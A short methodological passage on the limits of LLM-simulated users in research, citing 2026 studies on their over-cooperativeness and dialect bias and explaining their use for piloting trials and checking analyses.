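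*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulated users too cooperative and too positive in their feedback. Simulated users who rarely argue are a poor guide to how people react when an AI contradicts them. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

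Simulated users are useful for preparing a trial. Researchers can use them to find software faults and confusing instructions before real participants arrive. They can also generate artificial results in which, for example, AI users are exactly 3 points more overconfident than non-users, remove a fifth of the simulated participants, and check that the planned analysis recovers that 3-point difference. Researchers can't use simulated users to learn whether AI makes people more overconfident, because the answer would depend on how they had told the simulated users to respond.
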